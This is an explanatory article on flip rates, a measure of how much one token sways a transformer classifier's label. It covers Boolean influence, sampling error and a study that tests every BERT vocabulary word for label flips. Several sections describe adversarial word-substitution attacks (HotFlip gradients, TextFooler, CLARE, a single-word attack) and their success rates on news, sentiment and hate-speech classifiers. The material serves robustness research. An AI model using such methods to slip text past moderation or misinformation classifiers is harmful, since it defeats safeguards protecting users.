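# Single-token sensitivity of transformer classifiers: how flip rates measure the influence of individual tokens on predictions

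## What a flip rate is and how it is computed

Single-token sensitivity is how much a text classifier's output depends on any one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, in its input. Researchers usually measure it with a flip rate. They alter one token in each of many texts, run the classifier again, and count how often the predicted category changes. If one alteration in ten changes it, the flip rate is 10%. A flip rate can help show whether a few tokens drive a classifier's output, but it depends heavily on how the tokens were altered, which texts were included in the average, and what counted as a change. Two researchers can therefore measure the same model and honestly report very different rates.

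### From text to label

A token is the unit of text a model reads. Most common words are a single token, while rarer words consist of several, so changing one word may change more than one token. A transformer is a neural network that represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer. It does this through attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. The network computes the weights of this mix separately for each text, so a word's influence can depend on the words around it.

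To produce a category, many classifiers add one special token to the text and compute the answer from that token's final vector. The other words can affect the answer only through attention, which carries information from them into that vector. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, with the same kind of network as BERT, a widely used transformer that Google released in 2018. Other classifiers start from a language model, which predicts the next token of a text, and take the predicted token as the name of the category.

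The network outputs a probability for each category, and a separate rule turns these probabilities into one predicted label. With three or more categories, the rule is normally to pick the most probable one. With two, the label is "positive" when the probability of positive exceeds a cut-off called the decision threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives 0.5 as the default and explains why users often change it. A doctor who screens for tumours would rather follow up some false alarms than miss a cancer, and so may want a cut-off well below 0.5. In an insurance example, the best cut-off for the business is about 0.02.

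The choice of threshold can affect the flip rate because a label flips only when an edit moves the predicted probability across the threshold. For example, an edit that moves a probability from 0.03 to 0.01 flips the label at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.5, even though the network is the same.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, illustrates a flip with a line from a film review. Replacing "best" with "finest" in "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.91 to 0.30, although any reader would call both versions praise.

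### The definition and its variants

Write $f(x)$ for the label that a classifier $f$ gives to a text $x$, and $x'$ for the same text after an alteration at one position. A flip is the event $f(x') \neq f(x)$. Over a set $T$ of trials, each of them an original text and an altered copy, the flip rate is

$$\mathrm{FR}(f) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in T} \mathbb{1}[f(x') \neq f(x)],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The same name turns up for other quantities: Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, uses it for next-token choices that change when someone compresses a model, *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) for labels that change when the experimenter overwrites internal activations, and *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP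 Systems* (2026) for changes in which word an explanation ranks first.

Most of the choices that affect the flip rate are part of $T$, beginning with the alteration rule. A researcher can delete the token, replace it with a neutral mask, a random token or a similar word, or search for the replacement that most disrupts the prediction. Deletion moves every later token up one place, so it changes positions as well as content. A random word usually makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a flip may reflect the strangeness of the new word more than the importance of the old one. A synonym keeps the sentence natural but also keeps most of the meaning, so a word can matter a great deal and still have a low flip rate under synonyms. Search is at least as good at finding flips as random choice from the same candidates, and it can be far better. If exactly one of 1,000 candidate words flips the prediction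 at some position, random choice finds it 0.1% of the time, while an exhaustive search always finds it.

The flip rate also depends on how results are averaged across texts. Suppose a test set consists of a five-word text in which altering either of two positions flips the label, and a hundred-word text in which altering any of five positions does. Pooling all the positions gives a flip rate of 7 out of 105, or 6.7%. Averaging the two texts' separate rates gives (40% + 5%)/2 = 22.5%. The share of texts that at least one alteration can flip is 100%. All three figures are valid, but pooling gives long texts most of the weight, averaging by text weights every text equally, and the last figure measures how often someone free to choose the position could flip the label.

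To compute word label-sensitivity, Bhattamishra and colleagues replace each word in a sentence in turn with ten words drawn at random from the vocabulary and record the share of replacements that change the label. They average these shares over the words in the sentence, then average the results over the dataset. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) instead fixes the inserted word and defines κ as the share of correctly classified sentences that the word can flip. It defines ρ as one minus the mean of κ over the vocabulary.

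Averaging flip rates over tasks hides variation in the same way. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), the flip rate of the language model Llama 3.1-8B stayed between 5% and 11% across tasks, while that of Mistral-7B ranged from 15% to 38%, so a single average for Mistral-7B would not describe any of its tasks very well.

Some papers compare the new prediction with the correct label $y$ and count $f(x') \neq y$. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (2023) defines its "label flipping rate" this way. The two counts agree on texts that the classifier originally got right, because there $f(x) = y$, but they can differ on the rest. For example, if a classifier has 90% accuracy and an alteration changes none of its predictions, the flip rate is 0% against the original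 predictions and 10% against the correct labels. The κ of *Single Word Change is All You Need* avoids this problem by leaving out misclassified sentences, but it therefore doesn't measure the classifier's sensitivity on them.

Both counts differ from a loss of accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of texts whose predictions change from right to wrong, $b$ the share that change from wrong to right, and $c$ the share that change from one wrong label to another. The flip rate is $a + b + c$, and the fall in accuracy is $a - b$, so many predictions can flip while accuracy stays the same. *perturber* (2026), which presents a software library for small edits such as typos and doubled spaces, describes a case where swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers on each model but barely changed accuracy.

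Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found the same cancellation with a much larger alteration: about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words placed before exam questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the accuracy of Grok 4.20 without reasoning changed by 0.1 points, while its chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by 5.4 points on average.

In the public-health tests, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both flipped on about 19.5% of samples under one kind of perturbation, but Qwen lost 6.0 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8.0. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* infers that GPT-4.1-Nano flipped more correct answers, while Qwen more often changed one wrong answer to another. That is plausible, but a larger $b$ for Qwen would produce the same figures.

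A low flip rate does not mean that a classifier is good. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions*, compared ways of guessing which algorithm had encrypted a file. A rule that looked only at the file's size had a flip rate of 0% when they perturbed the contents, while a more accurate classifier that used the contents flipped 76.1% of the time. Neither was a transformer, but the same reasoning applies to any classifier. For example, a text classifier that gives every input the same label also has a flip rate of zero.

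### Influence and average sensitivity

Mathematicians had a cleaner version of the flip rate long before transformers existed. They study functions of $n$ bits, where each input is +1 or −1 and so is the output. A bit has only one other value it can take, which disposes of most questions about the alteration rule, and the average usually runs over all $2^n$ inputs with equal weight. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, calls a position pivotal on an input if reversing that bit, and nothing else, changes the output. The influence of position $i$ is the probability that it is pivotal on a random input:

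$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f] = \Pr_x\,[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})],$$

with $x^{\oplus i}$ standing for $x$ after the reversal of bit $i$. The sensitivity of $f$ at $x$ is the number of pivotal positions there, and the average sensitivity is the mean of that number over all inputs. It equals the sum of the influences, since both count the same pivotal pairs of input and position. Bhattamishra and colleagues divide it by $n$, and the quotient is the flip rate for a random position in a random input. (Even with bits the rule still matters a little: replace a bit with a random one instead of its opposite, and half the replacements change nothing, so every influence halves.)

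The idea came from voting, where a voter whose vote can never change the result has zero influence. According to O'Donnell, the geneticist Penrose introduced influence in the 1940s, and the lawyer Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965, then sued the board of Nassau County, New York, after proving that its voting system gave some towns zero influence.

An input can have a nonzero weight and still have no influence on the output. Let $f(a,b,c) = \mathrm{sign}(3a+b+c)$, where each input is $+1$ or $-1$. Since $b+c$ is at most 2 in absolute value, it cannot outweigh $3a$, and the output is always the sign of $a$. Reversing $a$ therefore flips the output on all 8 inputs, while reversing $b$ or $c$ never changes it. The influences of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, 0 and 0, and the average sensitivity is their sum, 1.

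If $a$, $b$ and $c$ now have equal weight, the output is $\mathrm{sign}(a+b+c)$, the majority value. In two of the eight inputs, all three values are the same, and reversing one doesn't change the output because a two-to-one majority remains. In each of the other six, reversing either of the two matching values flips the output, and reversing the third does not. This gives 6 × 2 = 12 flips in 24 trials (8 inputs times 3 positions). By symmetry, each position accounts for 4 flips, so each influence is 4/8 = 1/2 and the average sensitivity is 1.5.

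The table adds two other standard functions for comparison. OR is true if at least one input is true. Parity depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even, so reversing any one input changes it.

| Function of three inputs | Influences | Average sensitivity | Flip rate at a random position | Inputs that one chosen change can flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(3a+b+c) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 8 of 8 |
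| Majority | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 6 of 8 |
| OR | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 | 1/4 | 4 of 8 |
| Parity | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 of 8 |

The function determined by a single input has a lower average sensitivity than majority, so a random change flips its output less often. But someone who can choose which position to change can flip the output every time, compared with six times in eight for majority. A low average flip rate is therefore not evidence that a classifier relies on many tokens or that it would withstand an adversary.

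The last column, which Bhattamishra and colleagues call the critical sample ratio, is 8 of 8 both for the function determined by a single input and for parity, where all three inputs count equally. The ratio alone therefore does not show whether a few positions account for most of the flips, but the influences of the individual positions do.

These figures all weight the eight inputs equally, but in real text some inputs are more likely than others. O'Donnell grants that the assumption may seem unrealistic even for voters. Suppose the three inputs to the majority function always agree, as the words of praise in a rave review do. All three influences then fall to zero, although the output still depends only on those inputs. Redundancy among tokens lowers the flip rate, so single-token tests cannot distinguish a token that the classifier ignores from one whose information other tokens also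 carry.

The choice of inputs can also raise the flip rate. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) uses the OR function as an example. When all $n$ bits are false, reversing any one of them flips the output, but on the vast majority of inputs no single reversal does. With 20 bits, the average sensitivity of OR is about 0.00004, but a test set containing only all-false inputs would give a flip rate of 100%.

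### Sampling error and background noise

A flip rate measured on a sample of texts is an estimate, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ if the true rate is $p$ and the $n$ trials are independent. For a rate of 10% on 1,000 inputs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/1000} \approx 0.0095$, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 8.1% to 11.9%. Two models that score 10% and 11% on separate samples of this size are not statistically distinguishable.

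When no flips occur, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true flip rate $p$ may be above zero. An upper limit on $p$ is more useful in this case. The chance of seeing no flips in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of $p \approx 3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this limit, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons whose operations had so far had no complications. Zero flips in 1,000 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

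Single-token tests often violate the assumption of independence, because a text close to the threshold tends to flip at many positions and a clear-cut one at none. Twenty alterations in each of 1,000 texts make 20,000 trials, and for a flip rate of 10% the formula gives a standard error of 0.21 points. If the outcomes within a text have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the standard error is 0.46 points. A simple remedy is to repeatedly resample whole texts, with all their alterations, and measure how much the rate varies. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* does this 10,000 times for its own kind of flip rate, keeping each original text together with its altered copy.

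Some labels flip even when nobody touches the words. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 transformer classifiers and then varied only the technical conditions under which they ran. An exact repeat reproduced the scores bit for bit. At full numerical precision, changing how many texts the computer processed together flipped no label in 226,104 comparisons. (By the $3/n$ rule that would mean a rate below about 0.0013%, though the comparisons reuse models and texts, so the real bound is looser.)

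Changing the amount of padding, the filler that brings texts to a common length, flipped about one label in five among the classifiers built on the language model GPT-2, because it gave every real token a new position. It flipped no labels among the BERT classifiers. If a researcher deletes words from texts and lets the padding vary with text length, some flips that appear to come from the missing words may come from the padding. Researchers can prevent this by holding the padded length fixed or by testing the unaltered text at both lengths.

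Such a control is even more necessary for language models that sample their answers at random. Zhang and colleagues took 20 answers to each unaltered question, simulated experiments from those answers alone, and measured the apparent instability. They subtracted this noise floor from the real result. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) tests each token separately. It compares how similar the answers to the original prompt are to one another with how similar they are to the answers produced after a token is swapped, and computes a p-value for the difference.

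### Flips against changes in probability

A flip is a coarse measure of change. With a cut-off of 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.55 does not. Kasa and colleagues prove that the most probable label stays the same if $m > 2\,\mathrm{TV}$, where the margin $m$ is the gap between the two highest probabilities before the change, and the total variation, TV, is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. In the film review, the margin was 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82 and the total variation was 0.61. Twice 0.61 is 1.22, which is greater than the margin, so the condition did not rule out the flip that occurred.

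A flip rate depends on both how far an alteration moves the probabilities and how many texts lie near the threshold. Two classifiers can respond to a word by the same amount and have different flip rates because one is more confident. Kasa and colleagues found settings that changed almost no labels but still moved probabilities by tens of percentage points. Such shifts matter for a system that ranks or filters posts by their score.

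Measuring changes in probability also has limitations. An average change of two points may come from many texts that each change slightly without crossing the threshold or from a few that change a lot and cross it, and the average does not show which decisions changed. Probabilities also change less near 0 and 1, because the network first computes an unbounded score and then converts it to a value between 0 and 1. With two categories, a fall in the score from 10 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993, whereas a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. A word that greatly changes the score of a very confident prediction therefore barely changes the probability and adds nothing to the flip count, so its effect is clear only in the raw scores.

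In practice the measures are often correlated. Bhattamishra and colleagues also measured the distance between the probability vectors before and after random word replacements, and this distance correlated strongly with the rate of label flips across the models they trained on film reviews. Felicio found an even stronger relationship in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of language models, where the flip rate was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. This ratio probably does not apply to altered tokens, because the perturbations in that study lowered margins about as often as they raised them, whereas removing the only admiring word from a favourable review will mostly push the margin in one direction.

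## Testing every word in BERT's vocabulary

Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled ten random replacements for each word, while Lei Xu and four colleagues tried BERT's whole vocabulary. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, first posted in January 2024 and published in *Expert Systems* in July 2025, Xu's team put each vocabulary word into each position of about a thousand news articles and a thousand film reviews. They recorded which words could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Because they tested every word, the only sampling error in their count comes from the choice of texts.

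The project grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are texts deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels them even though the correct label has not changed. Programs that search for such texts usually try combinations of words. Xu's MIT thesis from February 2023, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, had proposed replacing a single word instead, which takes less computation. One word often seemed to be enough. When Xu and colleagues ran three existing attack programs (TextFooler, BAE and CLARE) on BERT, one-word changes made up between 17% and 39% of the successful attacks on news articles and between 49% and 67% of those on film reviews. The same words also recurred in these attacks. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business articles as technology news.

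*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reported a similar pattern in misinformation detection, where most of the successful attacks on BERT, the related model RoBERTa, and an older recurrent network needed only one substitution.

### The two measures, κ and ρ

Take $N$ texts that the classifier labels correctly and a vocabulary $V$. For text $i$ and word $w_j$, let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if the text has at least one position where putting in $w_j$ makes the predicted label wrong, and 0 if it has none. A word's single-word flip capability κ and the classifier's single-word robustness ρ, which is the share of all text-word pairs in which the word cannot flip the text at any position, are then

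$$\kappa(w_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} A_{ij}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{N|V|}\sum_{i,j} (1 - A_{ij}).$$

The ones in the second sum add up to $N|V|$ and cancel the denominator. Grouping the remaining terms by word gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} A_{ij}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j}\kappa(w_j),$$

so ρ is one minus the mean of κ. Suppose there are four texts and three words, and "online" can flip two of the texts, "never" one and "table" none. The values of κ are 50%, 25% and 0%, with a mean of 25%. Nine of the twelve pairs cannot flip, so ρ is 75%.

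Because ρ depends only on the mean of κ, it does not show whether some words can flip more texts than others. For example, ρ is 90% if every word can flip one text in ten, but also if one word in ten can flip every text and the other words can flip none. Telling these classifiers apart requires the individual values of κ.

### Estimating flips from gradients

Xu and colleagues tested about 20,000 of the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary, leaving out punctuation marks and word fragments. The news articles average 43 words and the film reviews 32, so an average news article has 43 × 20,000 = 860,000 altered copies. On a single Nvidia V100 processor, the exhaustive test took 720 seconds per news article and 415 seconds per film review. The two runs took 197 and 115 hours, so each can have covered only about 1,000 texts. Testing all 120,000 training articles in the news dataset would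 take the same processor 2.7 years.

A cheaper method uses the gradient, which gives the slope of a network's output with respect to each of its inputs. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used it to choose edits to text, mainly for a network that reads individual characters. (The "flip" in the name is the swap of one character for another, and has nothing to do with a change of label.) Let $x_i^{(a)}$ be 1 if position $i$ holds character $a$ and 0 otherwise. Swapping $a$ for $b$ lowers one of these inputs from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, the swap changes it by approximately

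$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

One run of the network and one gradient computation give these derivatives for every character at every position, whereas an exact test requires a separate run for each possible swap. In one example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted category of a news item about Soweto from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence.

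Xu and colleagues adapted the estimate to whole words in BERT. They first replace the word at position $k$ with BERT's mask, a special token that stands for a missing word, and write $s_k$ for the result. Let $f(y \mid s_k)$ be the probability of the correct label $y$, and let $e_w$ and $e_{\text{mask}}$ be the input vectors of word $w$ and of the mask. If $w$ takes the mask's place, the estimated logarithm of the correct label's probability is

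$$u_w^{(k)} = \log f(y \mid s_k) + \nabla \log f(y \mid s_k) \cdot (e_w - e_{\text{mask}}),$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the mask's vector. A 43-word article needs 43 runs and 43 gradient computations. After that, each of the 860,000 estimates requires only the product of two vectors.

Suppose that the vectors have two components and that the correct label has a probability of 0.80 with the mask in place, which gives a logarithm of −0.22. Let the gradient be (−2, 1). A word whose vector differs from the mask's by (0.9, −0.3) has an estimated log probability of −0.22 − 1.8 − 0.3 = −2.32, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10. For a word that differs by (0.1, 0.2), the estimate is −0.22 − 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.22, so the estimated probability stays at 0.80. The first word is therefore worth testing before the second.

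The formula approximates a curved function with a straight line from one point, so its estimates for words far from that point can be badly off. However, the method only needs the estimates to rank promising words near the top of the list. Some evidence from larger edits suggests that gradients can do this. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) altered 5% or 30% of the tokens given to six language models, and HotFlip's choices harmed predictions more than random tokens at the same positions in every comparison.

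*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes a common compromise between speed and accuracy, which is to rank the candidates by gradient and then run the classifier on a shortlist. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues does this in two phases. It first tests substitutions in order of their gradient estimates, lowest first, until $m$ in a row have failed. It then takes words that have already flipped many other texts with the same label and tests each at its most promising position, again stopping after $m$ consecutive failures. With the default $m = 512$, the algorithm ran the classifier 12,242 times per text on film reviews, about 2% of the 640,000 runs in an exhaustive test.

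This shortcut gives an upper bound on ρ, because it can underestimate κ for a word but never overestimate it. It counts a flip only after the classifier has produced a wrong label, and it can miss flips because it treats every untested substitution as a failure. On news the shortcut gave a ρ of 91.5%, against an exact value of 90.9%, and on film reviews it gave 86.4% against 83.8%. If the samples were comparable, it found about 93% of the text-word pairs that could produce a flip on news and 84% of those on film reviews.

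### How the flips spread over the vocabulary

The exhaustive test gave these results for BERT:

| Measure | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Mean κ | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Share of texts that 95% of words can each flip, at least | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Share of texts that words in the top 0.1% can each flip, up to | 38.7% | 49.4% |

The "up to" in the last row comes from *Single Word Change is All You Need*, but the paper's appendix gives "Linux" a κ of 49% on news, so 38.7% is probably the minimum κ for the top 0.1%.

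Nearly every word in the vocabulary can flip a fair number of texts, including words unrelated to the topic. This must be partly because a replacement also removes a word. If "table" replaces "never" in the review "I would never watch this again", the label may change because "never" is gone, and almost any other replacement would have the same effect. κ therefore combines the influence of the inserted word with that of the removed word. One could separate the two by measuring the share of texts that flip when the mask alone replaces some word, and comparing each word's κ with that share. The shortcut already runs the classifier on all the masked texts, so the comparison would need almost no extra computation.

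The strongest words can flip about three or four times as many texts as the average word, but they account for a tiny part of the total. Even if every word in the top 0.1% could flip every news article, those words would make up only 1.1% (0.1/9.1) of the text-word pairs that flip. On film reviews the limit is 0.6%. In the MIT News article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Chandler (2025) reported that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. That cannot be true of the exhaustive count. The claim probably comes from the finding that each of these words can flip up to about half of the texts.

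Most of the flips come from ordinary words. In the news data, 95% of words can each flip at least 6.5% of articles. If no word could flip more than that 6.5%, at least two thirds of the flippable pairs of word and article would remain. A similar cap on film reviews would leave nearly three quarters. By this measure, BERT's sensitivity is spread widely over the vocabulary, even though a few words are much more powerful than the rest.

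The most powerful words differ by task. Seven of the top ten on news relate to technology, while the top ten on film reviews are mostly negative words such as "never". Nouns make up 899 of the top 1,000 words on news but only 516 on film reviews, where 330 are verbs. The κ of 49% for "Linux" is even more striking because the news dataset has four categories of equal size. If "Linux" only pushes articles towards technology, it cannot flip the quarter that already have that label, so it would have to flip about 65% of the others. Xu and colleagues argue that one such word cannot turn a sports or business story into technology news, and that the classifier has probably learned a superficial correlation. Half the film reviews are favourable, so a word that only makes reviews look negative could flip at most about 50% of all reviews, and the top words come close to that limit.

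A word can have a high κ even if the classifier hardly needs it in texts where it occurs naturally. Xu and colleagues deleted each of the top ten words from training texts that contained it. Accuracy on news barely fell. An article about Linux, for example, usually contains other technical words that point to the same label. Accuracy fell further on film reviews, where deleting a word like "never" can change the meaning, but it stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. κ measures a word's power to override the rest of a text, not how much the classifier relies on the word when other evidence agrees with it.

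### What the choice of position adds

A text counts towards a word's κ if the word flips the prediction in at least one position. Suppose "Linux" can flip the prediction for a 43-word article only by replacing the fifth word. The article counts in full, but replacing a randomly chosen word with "Linux" would flip the prediction only one time in 43, or 2.3%.

For texts of a fixed length $l$, the flip rate of a word at a random position must lie between κ/$l$ and κ. At an average length of 43 words, a mean κ of 9.1% on news is compatible with a random-placement rate from 0.2% to 9.1%. On film reviews, the range is 0.5% to 16.2%. κ alone does not narrow these ranges, so it is not directly comparable with the word label-sensitivity of Bhattamishra and colleagues, which averages over positions.

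Longer texts also have more positions where a word could flip the prediction. If a word had an independent 0.3% chance of success at each position, it would flip 5.8% of 20-word texts and 12.1% of 43-word texts. But length doesn't explain the differences between the datasets. The news articles, the longest texts Xu and colleagues tested, have the highest ρ, and a hate-speech dataset averaging 23 words has the lowest.

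### Whether the meaning survives

κ counts a flip even if the new sentence is ungrammatical or means something else. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that if "good" becomes "bad" in "this was a good movie", the classifier ought to change its label. Real attack programs make such swaps too: *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes one that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a film review. Some of the flips in κ are therefore correct responses to a new meaning, and ρ treats them as failures.

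Strict rules for preserving meaning can sharply reduce the number of flips. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a word-level sentiment classifier, they required the old and new words to have similar vectors and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Even with up to two swaps allowed, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the correctly classified test sentences. Their classifier was an older convolutional network, so the figure doesn't apply directly to BERT.

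Xu and colleagues used a looser rule for their own attack, counting a flip as a success if a separate network gives the old and new sentences a similarity above 0.8. The attack tries the 50 words with the highest κ at different positions in a text, then picks the flip with the best combination of similarity and fluency. It succeeded on 82.7% of news articles and 93.5% of film reviews. The similarity score for a whole sentence can stay high after a drastic change to one word, because in a 43-word article the other 42 words are unchanged.

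They then asked crowd workers to judge 100 texts from each dataset on which TextFooler, CLARE and their own attack had all succeeded. Two workers rated each altered text. The table gives the share of ratings in which the worker judged that the original label still applied, and the average rating for similarity of meaning, from 1 to 5.

| Attack | News: label kept | Films: label kept | News: similarity | Films: similarity |
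|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word attack | 87% | 93% | 3.47 | 4.02 |
| CLARE | 82% | 83% | 3.37 | 3.96 |
| TextFooler | 80% | 69% | 3.40 | 3.93 |

With 100 texts, the five-point lead over CLARE on news could easily be chance, but the ten-point lead on film reviews is less likely to be. These ratings are weak evidence about κ, because the attack had already discarded the less similar and less fluent flips. Among all the flips counted in κ, the share of texts whose true label is unchanged could be much lower.

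The similarity scores are less reassuring. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes a minimum average of 4, at which raters on the whole agree that the meaning is the same. The single-word attack just reaches that on film reviews and misses it on news. The same paper warns against asking about similarity at all, since people may call two sentences similar just because they differ by a few words. This would raise the scores of a method that changes only one word.

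Ratings also vary a good deal between studies. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reported 92% agreement between the labels people gave to original and altered film reviews, compared with the 69% that Xu and colleagues found for the same program. In the earlier study, TextFooler attacked a recurrent network and people classified the texts themselves. Xu and colleagues used it to attack BERT and asked people whether a given label applied, with "not sure" as an option.

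Other ratings have been harsher. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people tended to disagree that the words substituted in several attacks preserved the meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to fool a sentiment classifier by changing words, and only 58% of their successful attempts kept the original sentiment.

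### Retraining the classifier

An obvious remedy for single-word flips is to train the classifier on altered texts with their original labels. Xu and colleagues continued training BERT for 20,000 batches. In half of each batch, they used the gradient to choose the most damaging substitution. For the other half, they picked at random among unaltered texts, texts with a random replacement, and texts with an inserted word that is much more common in texts with other labels.

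They compared this method with random replacement alone and with A2T, an earlier method that trains on adversarial examples. Besides news and film reviews, they used the hate-speech dataset and SST2, a second set of film-review sentences. All figures in the table are percentages for BERT, and the ρ values come from the gradient shortcut.

| Dataset | Measure | No retraining | Random | A2T | Gradient-based |
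|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | ρ, training set | 91.5 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| | ρ, test set | 90.1 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| | Attack success | 82.7 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 33.7 |
| Film reviews | ρ, training set | 86.4 | 98.2 | 90.4 | 99.8 |
| | ρ, test set | 77.2 | 80.7 | 76.2 | 83.1 |
| | Attack success | 93.5 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| SST2 | ρ, training set | 74.7 | 82.1 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| | ρ, test set | 76.6 | 79.7 | 74.9 | 80.5 |
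| | Attack success | 82.1 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| Hate speech | ρ, training set | 72.6 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 96.6 |
| | ρ, test set | 71.4 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 92.5 |
| | Attack success | 92.1 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 64.4 |

The gradient-based method gave the best result in every row, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points on news and fell by 0.2 to 1.3 points on the other datasets. Training took about 1.4 hours on news, compared with 15 hours for A2T.

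The gains are much larger on the training texts than on new ones. On film reviews, the share of text-word pairs that could flip fell from 13.6% to 0.2% on the training set, but only from 22.8% to 16.9% on the test set. A ρ close to 100% on training data is therefore weak evidence about how the classifier will behave on new texts. The average test-set gain was 8.7 points, largely because ρ rose by 21.1 points on hate speech. The average gain on the other three datasets was 4.6 points.

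Retraining on substitutions that the gradient selects could also make the gradient a worse guide to the remaining flips. The shortcut would then miss more of them, and ρ would rise without a matching gain in robustness. An exhaustive test of the retrained classifier would show whether this happened. CLARE provides a partial check because it does not use gradients. After retraining, its success rate with one-word changes fell from 59.6% to 41.7% on film reviews and from 49.0% to 25.2% on hate speech, so at least some of the improvement is real. When CLARE could change several words, its success rate fell much less, from 90.0% to 80.4% on film reviews and from 83.6% to 75.6% on hate speech.

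On hate speech, test-set ρ rose from 71.4% to 92.5%, so the share of flippable pairs fell by about three quarters. The success rate of the single-word attack fell by less than a third, from 92.1% to 64.4%. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a ρ of 92.5% still leaves an average of 1,500 words per text that can flip the label at some position, and an attacker needs only one that also passes the similarity test.

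The two measures can move in different directions. On film reviews, A2T lowered BERT's test-set ρ by a point but cut the attack's success rate from 93.5% to 69.3%. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gradient-based retraining raised test-set ρ on the same dataset from 72.7% to 79.6%, but the attack's success rate barely changed, at 73.4% compared with 73.2% before.

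## How many flips a task calls for

Some flips are correct, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, and how often a classifier should flip depends on the task. Changing one word in a news article rarely changes its topic, but changing almost any word in a sentence can affect whether it follows from another. The same flip rate can therefore be too high for one task and too low for another, so judging it requires a rough estimate of how often the correct label changes.

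### Block sensitivity

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, proposed block sensitivity as a measure of how many flips a task calls for. It is roughly the number of separate parts of a text that can each change the correct label when rewritten alone. Unlike average sensitivity, which covers only changes to one position at a time, block sensitivity lets several words change together. It also gives more weight to replacements that are likely in real text.

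Let $f(x)$ be a score from −1 for a clearly negative text to +1 for a clearly positive one. Take a block $P$, which can be any set of positions in the text, and imagine replacing the words there in every plausible way while the rest stays fixed. The sensitivity of the block is the variance of the resulting scores, and the block sensitivity of the text is the largest total that any division into non-overlapping blocks can give:

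$$s(f,x,P) = \mathrm{Var}\,[f(X) \mid X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P], \qquad bs(f,x) = \max_{P_1,\dots,P_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} s(f,x,P_i).$$

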